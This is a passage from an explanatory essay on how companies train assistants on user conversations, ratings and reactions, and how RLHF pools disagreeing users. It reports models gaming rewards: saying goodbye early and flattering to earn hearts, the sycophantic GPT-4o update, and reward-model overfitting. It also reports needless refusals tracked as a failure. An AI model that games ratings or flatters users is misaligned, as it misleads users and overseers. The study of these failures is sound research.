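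King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which businesses get privacy by default and the public has to ask for it. Paying isn't enough to get the business default, since subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans have the same training terms as free users.

The exclusions probably remove a lot of professional work from the data, but unevenly. They cover an engineer using a bank's company account but not a freelance programmer with a personal Max plan, whose coding sessions stay in the data. They also cover students whose university buys ChatGPT Edu, but not those whose university can't afford it. Both cases shift the data away from people at well-funded institutions, which should narrow the gap between advantaged groups and others.

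The API exclusion could do the opposite. Suppose a charity uses OpenAI's API to build a service that answers farmers' questions in Swahili by text message. Those farmers may never open ChatGPT, and by default OpenAI doesn't train on the questions they send through the service. OpenAI lets API customers share feedback, test data, or their inputs and outputs, but that choice belongs to the charity rather than the farmers.

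Excluding countries can also remove people who are already under-represented in the data. Microsoft does not train on conversations from Brazil, China (apart from Hong Kong), Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024), which first announced the training on consumer data, also excluded the European Economic Area, but no European country is on the current list. Microsoft says it is moving gradually partly because of local privacy laws. It also argues that more varied conversations help Copilot understand regional languages and cultural references. If so, the exclusion gives Nigerians more privacy but means Copilot learns less from them.

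Rating a conversation can make it available for training when it would otherwise be excluded. If an employee with a commercial Claude account clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic may train on the chat, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* page for commercial customers. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can prevent this by disabling ratings for everyone in the organisation.

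### Who refuses

None of the six companies publishes how many users have refused training, or who they are. Based on earlier research about defaults, King and colleagues expected few refusals because most people leave default settings alone, especially when the setting controls something they can't see. They did not measure refusals themselves. The message samples in OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT excluded users who had opted out of training, so the study can't show how they differ from other users.

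Anthropic made every existing user choose whether to allow training on their conversations, so it could report more about refusals than anyone else. It should know what fraction of users refused on each plan and in each country, but it has not released the figures.

Without data, it is reasonable to guess that refusals make the pool either less or more tilted towards advantaged groups. To refuse, users have to know that the setting exists and be willing to look for it, so those who refuse may be better educated than other users, and excluding them would reduce the tilt. But people with more to fear from exposure, such as someone without legal residence, have a stronger reason to refuse, or to ask their most important questions in a temporary chat. A company could then have plenty of conversations with poorer users but lack the ones about their most serious problems.

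### A worked example of shares

In this invented example, groups A and B have 100 people each. Forty people in A send an assistant 10 messages each, while 20 people in B send it 5 each. Half of A's messages come from work accounts that the company excludes. Users rate 2% of A's remaining messages and 1% of B's.

| Step | Group A | Group B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 50% |
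| Users | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Messages | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Usable messages | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Ratings | 4 | 1 | 80% |

Each step multiplies the ratio of A to B:

A/B = (people) 1 × (use) 2 × (messages per user) 2 × (usable fraction) ½ × (rating rate) 2 = 4

A supplies four ratings for every one from B, so its share is 4/5, or 80%. A factor above 1 widens the gap and a factor below 1 narrows it. Excluding work accounts cancels the effect of A's heavier use, but A's higher rating rate then widens the gap again. From the same users in the same week, a company would draw 67% of its data from A if it trained only on prompts and 80% if it trained only on ratings.

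If half of A's remaining users refused to let the company train on their conversations and nobody in B did, each group would supply 100 usable messages, assuming that refusers write as much as everyone else. But under rules like OpenAI's, the company may train on a conversation that a user rates, even if that user has refused. If the refusers kept rating at the same rate, A would still supply 80% of the ratings. If the company also accepted ratings from work accounts, as Anthropic may, and those users also rated 2% of their messages, A would supply eight ratings for every one from B, or 89%.

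## How conversations and reactions are turned into the next model

Meta has published the fullest account of how a company trains successive models on its users' conversations. The paper, *CharacterFlywheel*, covers 15 versions of a model, completed between March 2024 and March 2025. The model powers a service that lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. People use the service for fun and company, and Meta trained the model to keep them engaged. The results may not carry over to a general assistant such as Claude, which has other aims, including giving correct answers, but the training methods are fairly standard.

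### One round of training

Meta received far more conversations each day than it could train on, so it selected a subset. It first removed conversations that failed privacy or safety checks. Software then converted each remaining prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and discarded prompts that were very similar to others. If ten thousand people ask a character for much the same bedtime story, only a few of those requests remain, which leaves more room in the training data for unusual requests.

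In the third step, Meta adjusted the mix. At least 10% of the sample had to be opening messages, and no single character could supply more than 3% of the conversations. For features such as region and language, Meta matched the sample either to its traffic or to targets it had set in advance. If 60% of the traffic were in English, for example, matching the traffic would keep English at 60% of the sample, whereas a target of 30% would make each English conversation half as likely to be selected and each conversation in another language 75% more likely. Meta does not publish its targets or name the languages that had one.

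Meta also favoured prompts that the model had interpreted correctly and answered well, because they give a clearer training signal. This could filter out prompts from people whose language or dialect the model handles badly, who have the most to gain from better training. But Meta also controlled the share of difficult prompts, which may have restored some of these people's prompts.

Some annotators then read finished conversations, while others chatted with the characters and compared two replies at every turn. They ranked replies by how engaging they were, flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor answers. Meta dropped some pairs in which one reply was much longer than the other or had many more emojis, to keep the reward model from scoring replies higher just for their length or emojis.

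The main reward model learned from these rankings. Its scores, written r, imply a probability that an annotator would choose reply A over reply B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(r_A − r_B)})

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for who made each choice.

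Users' reactions had a smaller role than annotators' choices, which supplied the main reward throughout. Meta trained other models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, add a heart, click thumbs up, click thumbs down or write a comment. It used only the predictions for continuing and thumbs up, and only to help rank replies when it assembled examples for fine-tuning.

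Meta had found that the predicted reactions were too easy to exploit as a direct reward:

- Users rarely give a thumbs up to a clarifying question but do give one to the final answer, so the prediction favours long answers over questions.
- They tend to click at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so it favours flattery.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, such as image generation, so a model can predict the reaction from the topic and ignore the quality of the reply.
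- The prediction also depends too heavily on the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

To build the fine-tuning examples, Meta took recent prompts from users, generated several replies to each and kept the highest-scoring one if it passed a threshold. It trained Llama 3.1 70B on these examples and older data. In a short second stage, it used preference pairs to fix urgent safety and style problems. It then applied reinforcement learning, again on prompts from user traffic.

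Those prompts influenced the model's style as well as the topics it practised. In one experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model, so the model being trained earned no reward for using them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model was copying the style of earlier messages in each conversation, and reinforcement learning strengthened this tendency. Even if a company takes only prompts from its users, its new model may pick up some of the style of both the users and the old model.

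Recent conversations were much more useful for training than old ones. Meta trained one copy of a model on prompts from its latest version's traffic and another on prompts from earlier versions. In a live test, users engaged 10.6% more deeply with the copy trained on recent prompts, on a measure explained below. The reward model also quickly became less accurate on new conversations. One trained on data up to late September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of the comparisons of finished conversations from its own period, but on only 56% to 58% in the next three batches, where guessing would give 50%. A company that trains models this way therefore depends heavily on the people using its product at the time.

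### Fifteen versions

Before each release, Meta ran a seven-day A/B test, usually giving 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one. The test measured breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of time periods in the week in which a person engaged with the characters, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among people who engaged at all. Heavy users influence depth much more than light users do, because one person who goes from 100 messages to 200 raises the total as much as twenty people who go from 5 to 10.

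Meta's first seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024. Annotators preferred version 3 to GPT-4o in 37.4% of comparisons, and version 7 in 46.2%. The table gives the results for the eight versions after launch. The win rate is the percentage of prompts for which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. Internal traffic means conversations with Meta's staff and contractors.

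| Version | Date | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 2024 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | Sep 2024 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | Sep 2024 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | Oct 2024 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | Jan 2025 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
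| 14 | Feb 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta counts seven of the eight versions as improvements on both measures. Its figures show six, because version 8 fell slightly on breadth, though by less than the margin of error. If every gain had lasted and each version had built on the one before, the changes would compound to increases of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth over seven months. A one-week test can't show whether the gains lasted. Meta reports that total engagement grew over the period but does not attribute all of the growth to the models.

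Not all of the gains came from user data. Version 9 added image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% on its own, and version 10 began to offer pictures unprompted. Still, the results are good evidence that a company can use its traffic to make a product that people use more, which is the core of the data flywheel.

Version 12 was the clearest failure. It had the highest win rate of any version on user traffic, but its win rate on internal traffic was 43.7%, which was a warning sign. People used it no more often than its predecessor, and those who did use it engaged less. A reward model is least reliable for replies unlike those in its training data. Meta concluded that training had pushed version 12 towards such replies and had fitted it too closely to the sample of user traffic used to build the reward model.

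Meta then set a limit of 65% on win rates, with 60% as the ideal. It says later versions stayed within the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1%, and it had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version.

A problem with Hindi relates more directly to representational bias. The model often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, or added English translations they had not asked for. This happened partly because the reward model scored English replies to Hindi prompts too highly. Meta found the failures in its live traffic and collected extra training examples and preference pairs to correct them. On a set of hard cases, the rate of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

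Between versions 13 and 15, Meta's broader measure of whether the model replied in the user's language rose from 58% to 98% for Spanish and from 45% to 87% for Hindi typed in Latin letters. The problem lasted for months after the public launch before the records of badly served users helped engineers fix it. Version 14, which brought most of this improvement, also had the largest gain in breadth. Perhaps Hindi and Spanish speakers came back more often, but Meta does not break engagement down by language.

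### Training on hearts

Meta has also tried using reactions as a direct reward in its general assistant, Meta AI. Users can press and hold on a reply to add a heart, and about 0.1% of replies receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would return. New users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. These are correlations, and people who already like Meta AI may both give more hearts and come back.

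The team trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a user would add a heart to a reply. The training set had a million examples, each consisting of a reply, up to ten turns of the conversation before it and a label for whether the user added a heart. Users hearted only about one reply in a thousand, so the team raised the share of hearted replies in the set to 10%. Collecting those 100,000 hearted replies takes about 100 million replies. When given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the hearted reply higher 85% of the time.

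They then trained three versions of the assistant, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. All three also had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both learned from annotators. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in testing | Needless refusals in testing | Replies containing "bye" |
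|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28%, or 280 extra hearts per million replies, with the larger one. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller rise is about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies. This interval may be too narrow because the calculation treats every reply as independent. If a few users give many of the hearts, the true uncertainty is greater.

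The same training also reduced helpfulness, by about 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one, and both versions gave more unsafe replies. Users seldom reward a refusal, even when it is right, and filtering such cases out of the training data made little difference. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the researchers thought it useful mainly for tone.

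The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and they ended conversations too early. People often add a heart to the last message, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The version with the largest weight on hearts exploited this with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

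Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users already gave them most often. Because everyone who talks to Meta AI gets the same model, people who use it for companionship could set the model's tone for someone who wants help with a tax form and never uses the heart button.

### Learning from follow-up messages

A correction is more informative than a heart because it can explain what was wrong. To find corrections, developers usually give a conversation to a language model and ask it to label each message after the first. Liu and colleagues tested this on 109 conversations they had labelled by hand. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models appear to be much more accurate. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) checked 200 labels from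 gpt-oss-120b by hand and found that most of its positive and negative labels were correct.

Corrections often come from users who persist, since a person who gives up after one bad answer leaves none. Jin and colleagues found that after the fifth turn of a WildChat conversation, 83% of user messages tried a request again and included some feedback.

Liu and colleagues got their mixed results for complaints by training smaller models on replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote, some with access to the complaint and some without. Using the complaints raised the score of one of these models, Vicuna-7B, from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10 on short questions. On longer and harder requests, the score fell from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 the model had scored before any of this training. The researchers suggest that the harder requests already stated what the person wanted, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken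 wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the problem lies in the measurement. They asked two models to improve faulty replies from 1,000 real conversations. The larger model fixed the fault in 89% of cases when it saw the user's complaint and 70% when it did not. The smaller model did so in 53% and 26% of cases. Yet an AI judge comparing the two replies often chose the wrong one. When only the reply based on the complaint had fixed the fault, the judge chose it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

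Liu and colleagues also relied on automatic judges, so they may have underestimated how useful complaints are. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues used another AI model to judge whether a reply had fixed the problem, and on real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check. Their result is much better supported for errors they had planted themselves, where the agreement was strong.

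Their method also filters out complaints that concern only the person who makes them, which affects whose perspectives a model learns. A user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say that it should be vegan, and the researchers did not want that complaint to change the recipe for everyone. They had a language model decide which complaints should change the answer for all future users, and it kept 47.9%. In the earlier dinner example, "They don't drink" would probably count as personal, and the assistant would go on recommending wine. That may be right for most users, but a filter that classifies the majority's habits as normal and other people's as individual taste would keep removing corrections that could make the default less narrow.

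Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tried two ways of learning from WildChat users. In the first, they had a model rewrite its reply in response to the user's complaint, then trained it to prefer the new version. In the second, the model summarised each user's preferences from past conversations, and a reward model used the summary to choose among 64 replies. Ten human judges compared both methods' replies with those of the original model, Llama 3.1 8B. They preferred the first method's replies 72.6% of the time and the second's 74.0%.

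Most of the benefit from the rewrites depended on filtering. Unfiltered rewrites raised win rates in an automatic test by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 23.4 points when the team used reward models to discard poor prompts and rewrites. Those reward models were trained on other people's preferences, so earlier judgements influenced which new corrections were kept. For reasoning problems, the team simulated users who pointed out which step was wrong, and average scores rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. That result is little evidence of how real users would correct such mistakes.

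Peng and colleagues went a step further and trained a reward model on WildChat without any annotators' preference pairs. They sorted users' reactions into five levels, discarded the neutral ones and kept 186,000 examples with labels from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The model's score for a reply is the label it expects:

R = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7. Because praise is rare in WildChat, the team also counted relevant follow-up questions as mild approval. This is a reasonable guess, but people also ask follow-up questions when the first answer confused them.

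On RM-Bench Hard, which tests whether style and length distort a reward model's judgments, their larger model scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight reward models trained on preference pairs. On RewardBench, a more general test, their model scored 86.0%, lower than most of the eight. Training Llama 3.1 8B with the new reward model raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.1% to 62.6%, while training it with an established reward model raised the average to 60.4%. Users' reactions can therefore replace annotators' choices for some purposes.

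A few hundred reactions can also change which responses such a model prefers. The team found about 572 cases, or 0.3% of the data, in which users had complained about a correct refusal, and relabeled them. Without the relabeling, the smaller model's accuracy at preferring a justified refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer when the request was harmless rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The researchers, not the users, decided which refusals were justified. Most people would probably support that decision for dangerous requests, but the same procedure could override users on questions where people reasonably disagree.

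Both teams found that learning from more people helps. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10 users with the same total amount of data. Peng and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in users improved the reward model at every dataset size they tried. Companies thus have a practical reason to sample from many users. But neither comparison varied the kind of user, and WildChat attracted many people close to the AI industry. Peng and colleagues also used only English and Chinese conversations. More users from the same group might improve a model's general quality without making it suit people outside that group.

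### What ratings reward

The best-known failure of training on ratings was an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because of this behaviour. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

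In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not quantify the ratings' contribution, so the episode is weaker evidence about ratings than Meta's experiment with hearts, where nothing else changed.

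Users' approval was part of the reward in training the update, and it also helped the model pass its A/B test, in which the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. It has since added such tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems can block a release even when A/B results look good. OpenAI also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. These volunteers might catch flattery that annoys experienced users but miss other problems.

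Ratings of Claude show a related pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning that the assistant might lead a user to believe false things, adopt its moral judgements as their own, or hand over personal decisions. One example is a user who has the assistant write every message to a romantic partner and sends them unchanged. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type, a distorted view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

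In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs up more often than the baseline. This held for false beliefs, moral judgements and personal decisions. A company that trained directly on these ratings might therefore encourage replies that some users later regret. In a few dozen conversations, people said they regretted sending messages Claude had written for them. The problem may not be limited to user ratings, since Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained in Anthropic's style to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it too sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

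The comparison does not show that the disempowering content caused the higher ratings. Someone who seeks reassurance about a relationship may be more inclined to click thumbs up than someone debugging a program, whatever the assistant replies. Disempowering content also became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether Claude's behaviour changed, users came to trust it more, or different people began to leave ratings.

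### Who gives the ratings

None of these studies reports who the raters are. Han and colleagues give the share of replies that receive a heart, but not the share of users who give hearts, or their countries, languages, ages or incomes. Meta does not describe the people who clicked thumbs up on its AI characters, or the annotators whose choices mattered more. OpenAI does not say who rated GPT-4o. The argument about advantaged groups is therefore incomplete. There is good evidence that training can move a model towards what raters approve of, but hardly any about whether those raters are richer or better educated than other users.

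The raters' tastes may well differ from those of other users. Hearts pushed Meta AI towards a cheerful, chatty tone. When Jin and colleagues had a language model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations, 84.5% seemed to want serious, formal replies and only 4.9% casual ones. The contrast shows that a company could reach opposite conclusions about tone depending on which users and signals it relies on. It doesn't prove that hearts misrepresent Meta's users, because the two products attract different people.

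Developers can correct for some kinds of uneven rating. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes a hypothetical product in which 5% of replies get a thumbs up and 10% get a thumbs down. Two thirds of the ratings are negative, but half of all replies could still be good if satisfied users click 10% of the time and dissatisfied users 20%. A developer who knows those two rates can recover the true level of satisfaction from the clicks.

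Making the same correction for groups of users would require knowing how often each group rates. If women in Brazil and men in Germany were equally satisfied but the men rated twice as often, a company could give each of the women's ratings double weight. Han and colleagues have already broken down hearts by type of conversation. Breaking them down by language or country would need no new experiment, since companies generally know both for each conversation.

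## How training merges users who disagree

Most users of an assistant get the same model, so the company has to combine judgements from people who want different things. Some groups supply far more of those judgements than others, because of who uses the product, who rates answers and whose chats the company may keep. The weight each group gets follows from the formula that converts choices into scores and from a setting that controls how far training can move the model, so nobody at the company has to decide how much weight each group deserves.

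### One score for everyone

The formula given earlier for Meta's reward model is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets

P(A over B) = e^{r_A} / (e^{r_A} + e^{r_B})

Dividing the top and bottom by e^{r_A} gives the earlier version. If a share p of all choices go to A, the gap in scores that fits best is

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

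This is a sensible description of one person who usually prefers A but sometimes wavers. But developers fit it to choices from many people, without including who made each choice in the reward model's input. They treat the crowd as one person, and disagreement between people as that person's wavering. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical" user.

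Suppose that in the earlier dinner example, 70% of raters choose the answer recommending wine (A) over the one recommending sweets (B) nine times in ten. The other 30% choose wine one time in ten. The pooled share for wine is

p = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66

and the score gap is ln(0.66 / 0.34) ≈ 0.66. (That the two numbers match is a coincidence.) Fitted separately, the majority would have a gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2 and the minority a gap of −2.2. The reward model therefore describes someone who mildly prefers wine, and there is no such person among the raters.

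The developers then use these scores in reinforcement learning. They usually subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, partly to stop the assistant from exploiting errors in the reward model. Training maximises

(average score) − β · KL(π, π₀)

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π₀(y) is the same probability for the starting model, and β is the weight on the penalty. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which is zero when they are identical. The probabilities that maximise this expression are

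π(y) = π₀(y) · e^{r(y)/β} / Z

where Z is whatever number makes them add up to 1. Dividing the equation for A by the equation for B removes Z:

π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] · e^{(r_A − r_B)/β}

If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the first ratio on the right is 1. With β = 1, the odds of wine are e^{0.66}, or 1.94 to 1, so the trained model recommends wine 1.94 / 2.94 = 66% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are e^{6.63}, or about 760 to 1, and it recommends wine 99.9% of the time. The raters and the reward model are the same in both cases, but the weaker penalty reduces the minority's answer from 34% of recommendations to about 0.1%.

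### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) named the extreme version of this "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) The researchers point out that with no penalty, a 51% to 49% split among raters produces a model that always gives the majority's answer.

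Their main concern is the starting model. Even if the reward model describes the raters perfectly, the trained model reproduces the raters' proportions only when β is 1 and the starting model gives every answer equally often. The table applies the formula to the dinner example with three starting models.

| Penalty weight β | Wine, starting from 50% | Wine, starting from 90% | Wine, starting from 10% |
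|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 95% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 97% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.99% | 98.8% |

A strong penalty preserves any slant the model learned from web text and example answers, while a weak one amplifies the majority's preference. The results assume that training finds the exact optimum, which it may not do in practice.

Xiao and colleagues also looked at pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, a small open model. The starting model usually put nearly all of its probability on one answer in each pair, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This is weaker evidence of lost viewpoints than it seems, because the probability of an exact text falls steeply with its length. A short answer can therefore be vastly more probable than a long one that expresses the same opinion.

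Collapse isn't purely a mistake, because it can satisfy more users overall. Suppose a user is satisfied when the reply matches their group's usual choice, and the starting model gives both answers equally often. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 then raises the share of satisfied users from 56% to 70%, because the model stops giving the majority the answer they dislike. The minority's rate falls from 34% to about 0.1%. But even 34% is poor, since a guest whose hosts don't drink needs to hear about sweets every time. Varying the answer at random doesn't help much if the assistant doesn't know who is asking.

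### What the reward model cannot see

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In the dinner example, the rater's household is hidden context. If the prompt mentions that the hosts don't drink, that context is no longer hidden, and the reward model can learn to score sweets higher for such prompts. Pooling therefore does the most harm to people whose circumstances differ from the majority's in ways they don't think to mention.

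They proved that when there is hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer:

BC(a) = average over b of P(a over b)

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, but in a small simulation the learned scores followed the Borda count closely.

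Borda count reflects how many people prefer an answer, but not how much it matters to them. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot trained on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes, and mentioning the grant lowers an answer's value by 1 point for each of them but raises it by 50 points for each of the others. Mentioning it then adds 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 points on average. But four in five choices favour the answer that leaves it out, so the answer that mentions it scores ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.4 lower, and training removes the mention. The high-income customers gain almost nothing from this, while low-income students may not learn how they could afford college.

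A better formula would not fully solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average value from anonymous comparisons alone. They caution, though, that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous because it would give the most extreme people the most influence.

They also trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They then tested the models on pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The model trained only on the harmlessness choices preferred the unsafe reply in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on the helpfulness choices and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The raters differed in their instructions rather than their backgrounds, but the result shows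 with real choices that pooling can produce a compromise neither group asked for.

An answer's Borda count also depends on which other answers it is compared with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three answers and two equally large groups, each with a different favourite. Raising the third answer's share of the pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the two favourites, although nobody's opinion has changed. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the assistant on people's choices without a separate reward model.

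Pooling can also favour an answer that few people like best. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and others favoured each of the four responses, from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Borda count ranked the third response highest, although it was each group's second or third preference. Averaging the groups' estimated scores ranked "not at all likely" highest. They chose this question as an illustration, so it does not show how often such reversals happen, but they found similar ones in other Pew surveys.

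### How much a single model can lose

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved what they call an impossibility result. They compare the reward a group would get from a model trained only for it with the reward it gets from the shared model. With the constants collected into K, the loss for group u is at least

K · ε · (1 − η_u) / β²

where η_u is the group's share of the preference data, ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from everyone else's, and β is again the penalty weight. The proof assumes that scores are a linear function of fixed features of the answer, and that the group is more distinctive than any other.

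"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. If two groups want incompatible answers, no single model can be ideal for both, however a company trains it. The result is more useful for showing that a group's guaranteed loss grows slowly as its share of the data shrinks. The factor 1 − η_u rises from 0.5 for a group with half the data to 0.9 for a group with a tenth.

The drop was much sharper in their experiments. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences, and varied how many came from each.

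| Majority to minority | Reward model's accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the reward model was already no use to a group that made up a third of the raters. The team then trained assistants on such mixtures and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the starting model's, using each group's preferences. Across three pairs of groups, the minority's win rate fell from 52–54% when the groups were equal in size to 45–46% when the majority outnumbered it 10 to 1. By this measure, training had made the assistant worse for the minority than the starting model. The majority's win rate hardly changed as its share grew. The comparison used only 50 prompts, and the researchers had designed the groups to disagree.

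Gölz and colleagues ask a more basic question, which is whether training at least does well by users on average. They define a method's distortion as the best average value any model could achieve divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of what was possible. In their setting each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A number k, the same for everyone, determines how reliably people choose the answer they value more. (The paper writes it as β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty weight.) If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

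(k / 2) · (1 + e^{−k}) / (1 − e^{−k})

even with unlimited data. For k = 5, at which people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time, the limit is about 2.5.

A case adapted from their proof shows where the loss comes from. Suppose a fifth of users would get a value of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer, while everyone else would get nothing from A and 0.1 from any other answer. With k = 5, A wins almost all of its comparisons among the first group and 38% among the rest, or half overall. The other answers also win half of their comparisons, so the data show no preference for any answer. Yet A is worth 0.20 on average and the others only 0.08. As with the Pell Grant, comparisons barely reflect how much the minority needs the answer.

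RLHF can do worse than this limit. Without a penalty for departing from the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or about 6.4 for k = 5. With a penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with k. This exponential result depends on people having compared answers quite different from the starting model's usual ones, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers match those usual ones. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, reaches the limit exactly by looking for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average.

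These are worst cases, and losses on real preferences may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees and measured the distortion separately for each group. Nash learning without any information about groups had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group, which means a single well-chosen option would have given that group 28% more satisfaction. A method that used each person's group memberships reduced this to 1.08. Coffee is a fairly low-stakes choice, and the Pell Grant example suggests that losses would be larger where a minority has much more to gain.

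### How much real groups disagree

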